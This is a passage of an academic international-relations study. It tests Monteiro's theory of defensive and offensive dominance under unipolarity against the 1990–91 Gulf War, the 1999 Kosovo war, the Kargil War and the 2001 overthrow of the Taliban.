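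The choice of war plan is stronger evidence that Saddam expected opposition. Iraqi planners had drawn up two plans. Plan A would take two islands and a strip of Kuwait 30 to 50 kilometres deep, and Plan B would take the whole country. According to Chardell, Plan A was more likely until late July, when Saddam decided that holding all of Kuwait would give him more leverage to deter the United States and Israel.

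This also makes Iraq an odd leading example of salami tactics. Plan A would have taken only a slice of Kuwait, but Saddam rejected it in favor of the largest change available, eliminating a member state of the United Nations.

The evidence is limited. Saddam made his biggest decisions in tiny groups that kept no minutes, and Woods found no document recording the decision to invade Kuwait. Chardell reconstructs the final meeting, late on 1 August, partly from an Iraqi newspaper editor's account, and much of what Aziz and Saddam said about their reasons was said after the invasion. Iraqi aircraft had photographed military targets in Kuwait City on 11 July, so preparations to take the capital were under way well before the last talks with Kuwait failed. The American attack Saddam expected may have been only a few air raids, and nothing in this evidence shows that he foresaw half a million American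 troops in Saudi Arabia.

Saddam most likely expected some American response and thought he could survive it. If so, he misjudged how a war would go, not whether there would be one. A blunt warning from Glaspie might have stopped him if he had simply misread American tolerance, but if he already believed in an American plot, he could have taken the warning as further proof of it. When Glaspie met the Kuwaiti ambassador on 21 July, Saddam had the leading Baghdad newspaper present the meeting as evidence that the United States and Kuwait were working together against Iraq.

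### The deadline, and why Iraq stayed

The Security Council passed Resolution 660 on the day of the invasion, by fourteen votes to none, with Yemen not taking part. It condemned the invasion and demanded that Iraq withdraw immediately and unconditionally. The Council imposed a trade embargo four days later, and American troops began arriving in Saudi Arabia, at first to protect the kingdom. On 29 November, Resolution 678 authorised member states to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq complied by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted for it, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

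By January Iraq's leaders could have had little doubt that the threat was serious. James Baker, the American secretary of state, met Aziz in Geneva on 9 January with a letter from Bush to Saddam, which Aziz refused to accept. By the day of the deadline, Saddam had had more than five months to correct any mistake he made in August. That day he and his ruling council discussed the American attack they expected, according to a captured record summarised in the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein and the Revolutionary Command Council Discussing the Iraqi Invasion* (1991).

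Pride was probably part of it. A few days after the invasion, Saddam told his ministers that Iraq was returning a branch to its tree, and one after another they congratulated him. One called it an opportunity that would not come again in fifty years. They knew the decision was already made, and a president with such advisers was unlikely to hear how bad his position was. But he could accept humiliation when it suited him. In mid-August 1990 he gave Iran back nearly everything he had gained in eight years of war, which freed his troops on that border for use elsewhere.

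Kuwait was different because Saddam Hussein did not think withdrawal would make him safe. If Washington had been trying to bring him down before he took Kuwait, it would presumably keep trying after he gave it back, and he would face it with an empty treasury and an army seen as beaten. He told a Soviet visitor in October that the only alternative to invading had been collapse. A few years later he compared Iraq to an army that has halted in front of a minefield and will be destroyed by enemy artillery if it stays there. Bush's letter assured him that the Iraqi army would escape destruction if Iraq complied in full. But such a promise is hard to believe when nobody can hold the state making it to its word, for the reasons Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro give.

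Saddam also thought he could win, or at least avoid defeat. In February 1990 he had reminded his audience that the Americans left Lebanon "immediately when some Marines were killed", a reference to the 1983 bombing of their barracks in Beirut. Iraqi planners prepared for a long air campaign, followed by a ground battle that they hoped would kill enough Americans to turn the American public against the war. Iraq laid more than 1,300 naval mines in the Gulf, and on 29 January 1991, after twelve days of bombing, it sent a force from several divisions across the Saudi border to the town of al-Khafji. Iraq lost the battle, but its war college later made it a central part of officer training.

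The war went nothing like the plan. About 540,000 American troops and perhaps 200,000 from other countries had assembled by 17 January, when their aircraft began bombing Iraq and its forces in Kuwait. The ground attack began on 24 February and stopped after a hundred hours. Monteiro's 2014 book says Iraq's army was the fifth largest in the world, with more than 3,000 tanks, and puts American combat deaths at 148. When the Iraqis put more forces into a battle, they lost more men but did not kill more Americans. Nobody knows how many Iraqis died, and estimates for the military alone range from a few thousand to about 100,000.

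The result surprised Americans as well as Saddam. Many American forecasts before the war had predicted thousands of American deaths. It is hard to say that Washington held back private information, in Fearon's sense, about how the war would go, because Washington did not have that information either.

### Who could have protected Iraq?

Shortly after the war, Aziz complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." If the Soviet Union had still backed Iraq, he said, "none of this would have happened". Monteiro quotes the remark as confirmation that Iraq's lack of a sponsor made the war possible.

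The Soviet record partly supports him. Moscow had signed a friendship treaty with Iraq in 1972 and had supplied most of its weapons, yet it voted for Resolutions 660 and 678, both of which it could have vetoed as a permanent member of the Security Council. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called the invasion "an absurd decision" in an interview for the American documentary series Frontline. He offered Iraq mediation. In September 1990, before a summit with Bush, the Soviets hosted Aziz in Moscow to find out whether Iraq had any new ideas for a political solution, according to *From a conversation with the Deputy Prime Minister* (1990), a record published by the National Security Archive.

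Aziz went back to Moscow on 17 February 1991, after a month of bombing, and within days agreed on a withdrawal with Gorbachev, whose country was Iraq's old patron. In Frontline's *An Interview with Tariq Aziz*, Aziz recalled that Gorbachev was then to ask the Security Council to end the war and lift the sanctions. Bush rejected those conditions. He gave Iraq until noon on 23 February to start leaving, and the ground attack began hours after that deadline passed.

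The Soviet Union did not dissolve until December 1991, which is a problem for the theory. In 1990 it still had a veto, a huge army and thousands of nuclear warheads. Monteiro does not count it as a great power during the crisis, but he attributes Iraq's isolation to Moscow's "strategic retrenchment", which is a policy. If Iraq went unprotected because Gorbachev chose good relations with Washington, the same thing could have happened in a world with two great powers. Monteiro can reply that Soviet decline forced that choice. This reply has some merit, since Gorbachev needed Western credit and had just lost Eastern Europe. But because the Soviet Union was so close to collapse, we cannot use this case to separate the effect of its weakness from the effect of its policy.

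Even in earlier years, Moscow might well have refused to risk a confrontation for Iraq. Aziz told Frontline that Iraq had carefully stayed outside the Soviet bloc. When Iranian missiles were hitting Baghdad in the 1980s, he flew to Moscow to ask for missiles that could reach Tehran, and came home without any. His remark about the lost patron could also mean that a Soviet government with real influence in Baghdad might have prevented the war by forbidding the invasion.

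The absence of a Soviet sponsor explains American freedom of action better than it explains Iraq's behaviour. Washington could send half its army to the Gulf because it did not have to worry about a Soviet response there or in Germany. Saddam had foreseen this and thought the best course was to keep quiet for five years until new great powers appeared. But he did not think Iraq had five years, and shortly before the coalition attacked he told Arafat that he would have chosen a different time if it had been up to him. His reasoning was close to the logic of preventive war, with the weak state as the one unwilling to wait.

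### Stopping at the border

On the first night of the ground war, coalition forces were deep inside Iraq with almost nothing in front of them. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded them, said afterwards that they could have overrun the country from there, but that this "was not our intention". Resolution 678 authorised force to uphold the Council's demands over Kuwait and to restore peace in the area, which was a weak basis for marching on Baghdad. The Arab governments in the coalition had joined to expel an invader and might not have stayed to overthrow an Arab president.

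Aziz gave a similar explanation from the losing side. He thought that Bush had promised himself a war with few deaths, and that the fighting would have moved from open desert into cities. "And then what would he do if he drives towards Baghdad?" he asked. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later gave much the same reasons. Scowcroft also gave a regional reason in Frontline's *Oral History*. American policy before the war had aimed at a balance between Iran and Iraq, and a broken Iraq could not counterbalance Iran.

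In March 1991, Iraqis in the south and north rose against the government. Bush had publicly encouraged them to remove Saddam, but he let the Iraqi army crush them. That grim decision fits defensive dominance quite well, since a unipole that wanted a new government in Baghdad would very likely have taken this chance.

### Twelve years of enforcement

Saddam survived, and in 1993 he called the war "beneficial for us". The status quo that the coalition had restored still had to be enforced. *The Mother of All Battles* (Woods, Palkki and Stout, 2012) treats the invasion of Kuwait as the start of a single conflict with the United States that ended only in 2003.

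Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the ceasefire terms. Iraq had to accept its border with Kuwait and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. UN inspectors would verify the disarmament, and the ban on Iraqi oil exports would stay until they were satisfied. American, British and French aircraft barred Iraqi planes from the north of Iraq in 1991, to protect the Kurds, and from most of the south in 1992. American forces also stayed on bases in the Gulf, which Monteiro calls the first sizable direct American military presence in the Middle East.

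Some of this worked as deterrence should. When Saddam moved Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait in October 1994, the United States rushed in troops and he pulled back. The inspectors uncovered a larger nuclear programme than anyone outside Iraq had suspected, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But ordinary Iraqis bore most of the hardship of the embargo, even after the UN let Iraq sell oil for food from 1996. The troops in Saudi Arabia became one of Osama bin Laden's main grievances against the United States.

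Inspectors struggled to verify that Iraq had disarmed, because it had destroyed many of its weapons in secret in 1991 and kept poor records. By March 1994, when Aziz gave the interview that Pipes published as *The View from Baghdad*, Baghdad insisted that it had met the UN's demands and Washington did not believe it. Iraq had lied often enough to deserve the suspicion. But Bush had declared in May 1991 that he did not want to lift sanctions while Saddam was in power, and the Clinton administration took a similar line. Saddam therefore had less reason to comply, since doing so might not end the sanctions.

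These policies do not fit easily under defensive dominance. Disarming Iraq and patrolling its sky left it weaker than it had been on 1 August 1990, and the Gulf bases tied the monarchies more closely to Washington, so both power and alignments had shifted in the unipole's favour. Bush also authorised the CIA to work with Saddam's opponents, and in 1998 Congress made a change of government in Baghdad official American policy. Washington could defend these measures as the minimum needed to protect Kuwait from a man who had already invaded it, but to Baghdad they must have looked like an open continuation of the plot of 1990. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return until November 2002, four months before the United States gave up containment and invaded.

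## Kosovo, 1999: whose status quo was being defended?

On 24 March 1999 NATO, led by the United States, began bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of people inside its own borders. Although no army had crossed a frontier, Monteiro's 2011 article uses this war, along with the one over Kuwait, to illustrate defensive dominance. Nearly every government agreed in 1990 on where Kuwait's border was, but in 1999 Belgrade, Washington and the Albanians of Kosovo each had a different idea of the status quo. Whether the Kosovo war counts as defensive dominance depends on whose idea one adopts.

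### From lost autonomy to war

By 1999 only Serbia and Montenegro remained in Yugoslavia, and Kosovo was a province of Serbia. About nine in ten of its roughly two million people were ethnic Albanians. The Yugoslav constitution of 1974 had given Kosovo its own government, courts and police. In 1989 Slobodan Milosevic, who had built his career on the complaints of Kosovo's Serb minority, took most of this autonomy away. Albanians lost public jobs in large numbers and responded by setting up their own schools and clinics and a shadow government led by Ibrahim Rugova, who insisted on non-violence.

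Kosovo's Albanians had gained little from non-violence. Kosovo was not on the agenda at the 1995 talks in Dayton, Ohio, which ended the war in Bosnia, and many Albanians concluded that only violence would attract foreign attention. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a guerrilla force that wanted independence, started attacking Serbian police. It was small until 1997, when the state collapsed in neighbouring Albania and looters emptied its armouries. In early 1998 Serbian police killed more than fifty people in the village of Prekaz, many of them women and children from one family, and the insurgency turned into a war.

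Crawford (2001) wrote that the KLA had meant to provoke repression from Belgrade and had succeeded. Serbian police and Yugoslav soldiers killed civilians and, wherever they went, caused large numbers of people to flee. By September 1998 more than 230,000 people had left their homes, according to the United Nations. The Security Council demanded a ceasefire in Resolution 1199. Russia voted for the resolution but insisted that it did not authorise force.

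After NATO threatened air strikes that October, Milosevic withdrew some of his forces and let in unarmed monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose members include Russia and the Western states. The truce soon broke down. KLA fighters moved into areas that Serbian units had left, Serbian forces returned, and on 15 January 1999 they killed about 45 Albanians in and around the village of Racak.

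### What Belgrade refused at Rambouillet

In February the United States, Russia and four West European governments summoned both sides to talks at Rambouillet, near Paris. The proposed agreement would have kept Kosovo inside Yugoslavia but left Belgrade very little say there. Kosovo would elect its own government. Most Yugoslav forces would leave, the KLA would disarm, and a NATO-led force of nearly 30,000 would enforce the deal. After three years an international meeting would work out a final settlement, taking into account, among other things, the will of the people. Nine in ten inhabitants were Albanian, so the people would clearly want independence.

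An appendix also gave NATO troops free passage throughout Yugoslavia and immunity from its courts. Critics of the war, including Henry Kissinger, thought no government could have signed this and called the text a pretext for bombing. That would make Rambouillet an example of what Phil Haun describes, a demand that the stronger state expects the weaker one to reject. The talks fit this description only partly. The Albanians also refused to sign in February, because the text did not promise independence, and NATO could hardly bomb Serbia for rejecting a deal that the Albanians had rejected too. The Albanians signed on 18 March, after weeks of American pressure. NATO officials described the appendix as standard language they would have been willing to discuss.

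Milosevic had enough reason to refuse even without the appendix. Accepting would have let a foreign army into Serbia to supervise what looked like a three-year transition to Kosovo's secession, and he owed his position to his promise never to lose Kosovo. Yet he had accommodated Washington at Dayton, where he accepted NATO troops in Bosnia and conceded Serb-held districts of Sarajevo. Monteiro's theory treats recalcitrance as a property of states, but here it seems to have depended on what Washington was asking for.

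Monteiro attributes the war to Serbian leaders overestimating how much ethnic violence the United States would tolerate. This is plausible for 1998 but less so for March 1999, when NATO had already authorised air strikes and the American envoy Richard Holbrooke went to Belgrade to deliver a last warning. By Holbrooke's account, Milosevic said he understood that bombing would follow. *Sending Credible Signals*, a study of NATO's coercive diplomacy in the Balkans, points to the same puzzle, since NATO's threats worked in October 1998 but failed a few months later, when they were even plainer.

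Milosevic may have resisted in March because NATO had threatened too often without acting, but the size of the demand probably mattered more. In October he had to admit some unarmed monitors, and in March he had to hand over a province. Sechser's argument that powerful states can underestimate what their targets would lose by yielding fits this sequence better than the idea that Milosevic simply misread American resolve.

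### Waiting for the alliance to split

The political scientist Barry Posen (2000) argued in *The War for Kosovo* that Milosevic most likely had some idea of how a war with NATO would end. Serbia could not beat NATO's aircraft, but it might divide NATO's members over Kosovo. As long as a split seemed possible, Milosevic had reason to keep fighting.

Milosevic had good reason to expect NATO to lose patience. The alliance's nineteen members made decisions by consensus. Most Greeks opposed the bombing, the Italian government favoured a pause, and the Greens in Germany's governing coalition had a strong pacifist wing. On the first night President Bill Clinton said publicly that he did not intend to send troops into Kosovo to fight. Many officials in NATO capitals, for their part, expected Milosevic to give in after a few days. To wait out the bombing, the Yugoslav army hid its vehicles and kept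 many of its air-defence radars switched off.

Serbian forces had begun a new offensive in Kosovo shortly before the first strikes. Once the bombing started, they drove out Albanians en masse, and about 850,000 people fled or were forced over the border, mostly into Albania and Macedonia. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the war, blamed the bombing for setting off the refugee crisis. Whoever was to blame, the expulsions damaged Milosevic's strategy. Western governments might have tired of bombing a small country over its domestic affairs, but columns of refugees on the evening news made it very hard to justify giving up. NATO's blunders, including the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May, strained the alliance but did not break it.

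### Russia as a sponsor

Belgrade also hoped for help from Moscow, its traditional ally. Russia had nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council, but the veto gave Belgrade little protection because NATO avoided it by never asking the Council to authorise the bombing. Two days into the war, Russia proposed a resolution demanding that NATO stop. It failed by twelve votes to three, with only China and Namibia joining Russia in favour. Moscow suspended its cooperation with NATO and sent an intelligence ship to the Adriatic, but it did not send troops or the modern air-defence missiles that might have made the bombing dangerous for NATO's pilots.

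Drawing on Posen's study, Monteiro argues that Serbia held out partly to give Russia time to raise the pressure on NATO to stop. But Russian support weakened. On 6 May Russia and the G7 agreed on a plan that combined UN peacekeepers with a guarantee of Yugoslavia's territorial integrity. When Milosevic still refused, Moscow began to press him to accept. On 2 June the Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, and the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, who represented the European Union, arrived in Belgrade with a single set of terms. The Serbian parliament accepted them the next day.

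Russia's financial troubles explain much of this. It had defaulted on its debts in August 1998 and was negotiating a new loan from the International Monetary Fund, in which Western governments had the largest say. President Boris Yeltsin was furious with NATO but did not want to sacrifice relations with the West for Milosevic. Monteiro expects this reluctance from a major power.

Russia's other difficulty was distance. On 12 June about 200 Russian soldiers drove from Bosnia to the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, and got there before NATO did. Moscow wanted to fly in a few battalions as reinforcements, but Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, which had been Soviet allies ten years earlier, would not let the aircraft through. Russia could not overcome their refusal even with thousands of nuclear warheads, and the contingent was stuck at the airport until Russia agreed to join the peacekeeping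 force without a sector of its own.

The case therefore supports Monteiro's claim that only another great power makes a good sponsor. In terms of the two-period model, Russia never raised the unipole's cost of fighting enough to matter. Serbia may even have been worse off for a time than it would have been with no sponsor, because the hope of Russian help gave Milosevic a reason to endure more bombing.

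Russia was too weak in 1999 to stop the war against Serbia, but it was not indifferent, and it remembered the experience. Volsky (2013), in *Tying Down the Gullivers*, treats the Kosovo crisis as a case of "soft balancing", in which states use diplomacy and other means short of arms and alliances to constrain the strongest one. The Russian politician Alexei Arbatov (2000) saw the crisis as the end of the post-Cold War era, and the Cato Institute judged that it had driven relations between Washington and Moscow to their lowest point since the Cold War.

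### The settlement

NATO suspended the bombing on 10 June, after 78 days and without losing anyone in combat. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by the air strikes. Estimates of the number of Albanians whom Serbian forces killed during the same weeks run to around 10,000. On the day the bombing stopped, the Security Council passed Resolution 1244 by fourteen votes to none, with China abstaining. Its terms differed from the Rambouillet text in ways that mattered to Belgrade:

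| | Rambouillet text | Resolution 1244 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign troops | NATO-led force in Kosovo, with passage through all of Yugoslavia | UN-authorised force with a large NATO part, in Kosovo only |
| Yugoslav and Serbian forces | Most leave; some border guards stay, and some police for a time | All leave; a small number may return for set tasks |
| Government of Kosovo | Elected Kosovo institutions | UN administration, with self-government growing under it |
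| Final status | International meeting after three years | Political process with no date |
| Yugoslavia's territorial integrity | Affirmed | Affirmed |

Posen concluded that Milosevic settled once he saw that the alliance would hold, that he got better terms than Rambouillet had offered, and that his strategy "on the whole worked surprisingly well". The table partly supports this. Serbia kept foreign troops out of the rest of the country, and the UN mandate gave Russia a veto over any later resolution on Kosovo's future. But Serbia also lost the border guards and police that Rambouillet would have let it keep, and it lost bridges, power stations, factories and lives in getting the better terms. The result looks much less impressive when compared with what Serbia might have got by bargaining in March instead of refusing.

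Historians still disagree about which pressure did most to make Milosevic give in. RAND's *The Conflict over Kosovo* focuses on how the bombing affected Serbia's people and leaders. By late May NATO was also hitting the electricity grid, and the allies were discussing a ground invasion more seriously. Milosevic lost Russia's support at the same time, so we cannot tell from this case how long he would have held out if Russia had kept backing him.

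### Was this defensive dominance?

Monteiro seems to have changed his classification of Kosovo. His 2011 article treats the war as defensive dominance, and his 2013 summary of his book still lists it that way, together with the Gulf War and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan. But Taliaferro, reviewing the published book in the discussion by Wohlforth and colleagues, reports that it uses Kosovo, alongside Iraq in 2003, to illustrate offensive dominance, and that it describes American strategy in Europe as offensive from 1991 to 2000. The summary of the relevant chapter, *Conflict in the Post–Cold War Era* (2014), mentions the war without assigning it to either strategy.

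There is a decent argument for the defensive label. NATO governments did not want to redraw the map; they wanted, in a phrase Crawford quotes, "Serbia out of Kosovo, not Kosovo out of Serbia". They feared that refugees would destabilise Macedonia, which had a large and discontented Albanian minority, and that the fragile settlement in Bosnia would follow. On this view, Milosevic was upsetting an order that the allies had spent years patching together, and the bombing restored it. Monteiro's 2011 article also refers to restoring Kosovo's autonomy, which makes it sound as if the war returned something Belgrade had taken.

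But Kosovo had lost its autonomy ten years earlier, in 1989, before the world became unipolar by Monteiro's own dating. In Kuwait, the coalition was defending a status quo that had existed only seven months before. If a unipole can call any past arrangement the status quo, it can describe almost any revision as a restoration. In 1998 the KLA was trying to change who controlled the territory, and Serbia was defending its existing hold on the province with great brutality.

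A government can terrorise its own citizens without altering any of Monteiro's three components of the status quo. The flight of refugees threatened to unsettle neighbouring states, which brings Kosovo closer to his definition, but that argument still depends on a forecast about Macedonia that need not have come true. A unipole that goes to war over how another state treats its people may be acting admirably, but it is enforcing a standard of conduct rather than the status quo as Monteiro defines it. The National Interest's *American Ascendancy-And the Pretense of Concert* made a similar observation at the time, locating the war's importance in the forceful assertion of a Western norm with "explosive potentialities" for many other sovereign states.

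The outcome also changed more than it preserved:

- On territory, the legal border stayed where it was in 1999, but Serbia no longer governed anything on the Kosovo side.
- On alignments, Kosovo became home to a large American base and one of the most pro-American populations anywhere. Milosevic fell in October 2000, after an election in which Washington had openly supported the opposition, and a friendlier government took over.
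- The global distribution of power hardly moved, because Serbia had so little of it.

American policy elsewhere in Europe supports the same conclusion. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO twelve days before the bombing began. In the introduction to the book, Monteiro writes that the Bush and Clinton administrations maintained, and often increased, the American role in Europe. Taliaferro treats preserving NATO, expanding it and fighting Serbia as parts of one effort to make American military dominance in Europe more secure.

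The offensive label is also hard to apply, because it covers only changes in the unipole's favour and there was little apparent American interest in who policed Pristina. Washington hesitated for a year, ruled out a ground war and would probably have accepted a Serbia that kept Kosovo and behaved better. On balance, the published book's classification, as Taliaferro reports it, fits the definitions better than the 2011 one. Still, the motive was closer to keeping order than to gaining an advantage, and Monteiro's scheme has no category that fits such a war well.

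The label matters because the 2011 article attributes only two American wars, Kuwait and Kosovo, to defensive dominance. Monteiro puts the overthrow of the Taliban under the offensive turn of late 2001, so without Kosovo only Kuwait remains. He expects both forms of dominance to end in wars with recalcitrant minor powers, so the bombing of Yugoslavia would support his wider theory under either label. But if it was not a case of defensive dominance, it would no longer show that a unipole gets into such wars when it wants nothing changed. Wohlforth had asked in his 2012 review for more evidence that Kosovo fitted the argument, and the reclassification suggests that he was right to ask.

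### Independence in 2008

Kosovo never returned to Serbian rule. The UN ran it for almost nine years while talks on its final status produced no agreement, and in 2007 Ahtisaari, by then the UN's envoy, recommended independence under international supervision. Russia blocked the plan in the Security Council. Kosovo's parliament declared independence anyway on 17 February 2008, and the United States recognised it the next day. More than a hundred states have done the same, but Serbia, Russia, China and five members of the European Union have not.

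Kosovo's independence was not the plan in 1999. American officials opposed it then and pressed the Albanians hard to sign a text without it. But it was a foreseeable result of what NATO did. Once every Serbian soldier and policeman had left, Belgrade could have recovered control only by force, against the people NATO had gone to war to protect. The bombing changed who controlled the territory, and US recognition of Kosovo in 2008 brought the law, in Washington's view, into line with that change.

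For a weak state, the most worrying part of the story is that Milosevic accepted terms affirming Yugoslavia's territorial integrity, and less than a decade later the strongest state behind those terms recognised the breakaway province. American officials pointed out that Milosevic was gone, Yugoslavia no longer existed and negotiation had failed, and they insisted that Kosovo's history made it a special case. But a government deciding whether to yield to a unipole will care less about these arguments than about whether the assurance lasted. Kosovo is one of the clearest examples since the Cold War of the commitment problem as a weak state faces it.

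Russia treated Kosovo as a precedent, citing it when it recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia in August 2008 and again when it annexed Crimea in 2014. The comparisons left out a good deal, including the expulsion of 850,000 people from Kosovo. They were still useful to Moscow because Western governments had shown that a border could change without the consent of the state that lost the territory.

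### The Kargil War

While NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, went to war in the Himalayas. In early May 1999 India discovered that Pakistani soldiers, at first passing as local militants, had occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. The posts near the town of Kargil overlooked the road that supplied Indian troops further north. India retook the heights with infantry, artillery and air strikes, but kept its forces on its own side of the line. On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met Clinton in Washington and agreed to withdraw. The fighting ended on 26 July, after more than a thousand deaths.

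Monteiro calls the Kargil war the only war between major powers in the unipolar era up to 2011. It is awkward for his theory, under which such wars are unlikely during defensive dominance, and he explains it by American preoccupation with Kosovo. As evidence, he cites the date the war began and the fact that Clinton demanded a Pakistani withdrawal only after the bombing of Yugoslavia had ended.

The starting date is weak evidence. Pakistan had been planning such an operation for years, and according to several later accounts, small Pakistani parties crossed the line during the winter, before NATO began bombing. The season is a simpler explanation. Indian troops left the highest posts when the snow came and returned in spring, so anyone who wanted to take them without a fight had to do it in between, whether or not there was a war in Kosovo.

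It is also unclear what a less busy United States would have done differently. Washington was never going to send an army to Kashmir to fight a nuclear-armed state. Its influence there came from diplomacy and Pakistan's need for foreign loans, and an air war in the Balkans reduced neither. Kosovo may have taken up senior officials' limited attention, but nobody has shown that Pakistan's planners counted on that. They had a more direct reason for confidence, since India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and Pakistan could hope that India would not dare to escalate.

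Clinton's intervention in July, three weeks after the bombing stopped, fits Monteiro's suggestion, but it fits another explanation equally well. By then India had recaptured several of the most important heights, and Sharif, who had asked for the meeting, needed a way out of a war that Pakistan was losing. The United States had also begun pressing Pakistan in June. A better test would compare how often wars between other states break out when the unipole is fighting and when it is not, because a single war that began while the unipole was fighting could be a coincidence.

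## Afghanistan, 2001: from self-defence to replacing a government

The United States started bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, less than four weeks after al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on American soil. Like Iraq in 1990 and Serbia in 1999, the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, had not attacked the United States, but they were sheltering the group that had. By December the Taliban had lost control of the country, and a war that began as self-defence had put a new government in Kabul. The Taliban regained power almost twenty years later.

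### Bin Laden and his hosts

The Taliban were an Islamist movement, led mostly by Pashtun clerics, that captured Kabul in 1996 and held about nine-tenths of the country by 2001. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised them as Afghanistan's government. The government they had driven out kept the country's seat at the United Nations, and its forces, known as the Northern Alliance, still held territory in the north-east.

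Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's Saudi founder, had arrived from Sudan in May 1996, before the Taliban controlled the area where he landed. He brought the Taliban money and Arab fighters. In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people, and President Clinton responded by firing cruise missiles at its Afghan camps. Turki al-Faisal, then the head of Saudi intelligence, later said that Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, had agreed that summer to hand bin Laden to Saudi Arabia but changed his mind after the missile strikes.

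The Security Council then tried sanctions. In Resolution 1267, of October 1999, it demanded that the Taliban surrender bin Laden to a country that would try him, and when they did not, it grounded their airline abroad and froze their funds. In Resolution 1333, of December 2000, it added an arms embargo on Taliban territory and told other governments to withdraw their military advisers, a demand aimed at Pakistan. Russia, which accused the Taliban of helping rebels in Chechnya, co-sponsored the second resolution with the United States. The Taliban suggested various trials before Islamic judges but never agreed to the transfer the Council wanted.

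### The ultimatum and the refusal

The day after the attacks of 11 September, the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence in Resolution 1368, and NATO invoked its mutual-defence clause for the first time. On 20 September President George W. Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, close the training camps and let Americans inspect them, and free the foreign aid workers they had jailed. He said he would not negotiate, but he did not ask the Taliban to give up power.

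On the same day, a large assembly of clerics in Kabul advised the Taliban to persuade bin Laden to leave voluntarily. Omar would not force him out, partly, it seems, because he did not believe the American threat. Abdul Salam Zaeef, the Taliban's ambassador to Pakistan, wrote in his memoirs that Omar thought there was less than a 10 percent chance that the United States would go beyond threats. Omar had some grounds for this view, since the United States had answered the embassy bombings with one night of missiles and had not retaliated after al-Qaeda killed seventeen sailors on the USS *Cole* in October 2000.

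Omar publicly explained his refusal to surrender bin Laden in terms of honour and religion. He told a Pakistani journalist that he did not want to go down in history as a man who had betrayed his guest. He had held the title Commander of the Faithful since 1996, and a leader whose authority rested on that title would have found it very hard to give a Muslim to an American court. He told the Voice of America that if he were afraid of an attack, he could have surrendered bin Laden after the last one. America could hit Afghanistan again, he said, and this time Afghanistan did not even have a friend. Tariq Aziz had said much the same about Iraq ten years earlier.

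These explanations partly conflict, because Omar would not have needed much courage to refuse if he thought an attack unlikely. A week after the bombing began on 7 October, a Taliban deputy prime minister offered to send bin Laden to a third country if the bombing stopped and the Americans produced evidence. The Taliban had been less forthcoming before the bombing, so misjudgement probably explains some of their earlier stubbornness. But the offer still fell short of Bush's demands, and it is unclear whether Omar had approved it.

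Washington had its own reasons to reject such offers. For years the Taliban had told American diplomats that bin Laden was under control and could not threaten anyone from Afghan soil. After the September attacks, nobody in Washington was likely to believe another such promise. This was a commitment problem in which the weak state, not the strong one, could not make a credible promise.

### How the regime fell

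The Americans sent very few soldiers. CIA officers had joined the Northern Alliance in late September, and special forces teams followed in October to direct air strikes onto the Taliban's lines. The Alliance took the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif on 9 November. Pashtuns and the Pakistani government feared Alliance rule in Kabul, and Bush publicly asked the Alliance to stay out of the city, but the Taliban fled and the Alliance entered on 13 November. About a dozen Americans had died by the time Kandahar, the Taliban's home base, fell on 7 December.

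Two days before Kandahar fell, Afghan factions meeting in Bonn agreed on an interim government under Hamid Karzai, a Pashtun whom the Americans supported. Bin Laden, the main American target, escaped into Pakistan that month, and Omar also got away. The United States had removed a government, which it had not demanded in its ultimatum.

### Defensive or offensive dominance?

In his 2011 article, Monteiro places the overthrow of the Taliban in the period of offensive dominance that began in late 2001, but his detailed evidence for that strategy comes from Iraq. The summary of the relevant chapter in his 2014 book lists Afghanistan among four major operations in which, according to Monteiro, American preponderance helped to produce war, but does not specify which strategy the operation belonged to. Afghanistan is also not among the case studies in the chapter outline he circulated in 2013.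 His clearest account is in his 2015 reply in Wohlforth and colleagues, where he wrote that the attacks led Washington to expect worse consequences from continuing with defensive dominance, so it went on the offensive and invaded Afghanistan and Iraq.

There is a reasonable case for calling the war defensive. The United States was answering an attack, sought no territory and had broad international support. On 11 October, with the bombing under way, Bush said he would reconsider the campaign if the Taliban handed over bin Laden and his followers that day. The offer suggests that the United States was not set on removing the Taliban whatever they did, though Bush may have made it because he was sure they would refuse.

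Other evidence suggests the opposite. On 30 September, Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, sent Bush a memo proposing that the war should produce new regimes in Afghanistan and at least one other state that supported terrorism. In early December, Taliban leaders near Kandahar approached Karzai about surrendering, and Rumsfeld ruled out any deal that would let Omar go free. By then the Taliban could no longer have kept power, and the question was whether they could live quietly under someone else's government.

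Monteiro's definition depends on what the unipole tries to change, whatever its reasons for fighting, so a state can act in self-defence and still revise the status quo. Afghanistan's borders did not change and the global distribution of power barely moved, but the country's alignment changed completely. It went from having almost no allies to being an American client with American bases, and in 2012 Washington named it a major non-NATO ally. The offensive label therefore fits the outcome and, from some point that autumn, American aims, but it poorly describes the demands of 20 September.

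American lawyers could also have tried arguing that the United States was reinstating a recognised government, as the coalition had in Kuwait, because most of the world had never recognised the Taliban and Burhanuddin Rabbani's government still held the UN seat. But the Bonn settlement passed over Rabbani in favour of Karzai and set out a path to a new constitution and elections. *Beyond Good and Evil*, a student paper published by E-International Relations, classes American strategy in Afghanistan from Bonn until the 2004 election as primacy, which Monteiro counts as offensive dominance. The paper also shows that Washington was slow to take up the political side of that strategy. After spending $4.5 billion on the invasion, it pledged $296 million at a donors' conference in January 2002, about 5 percent of the total.

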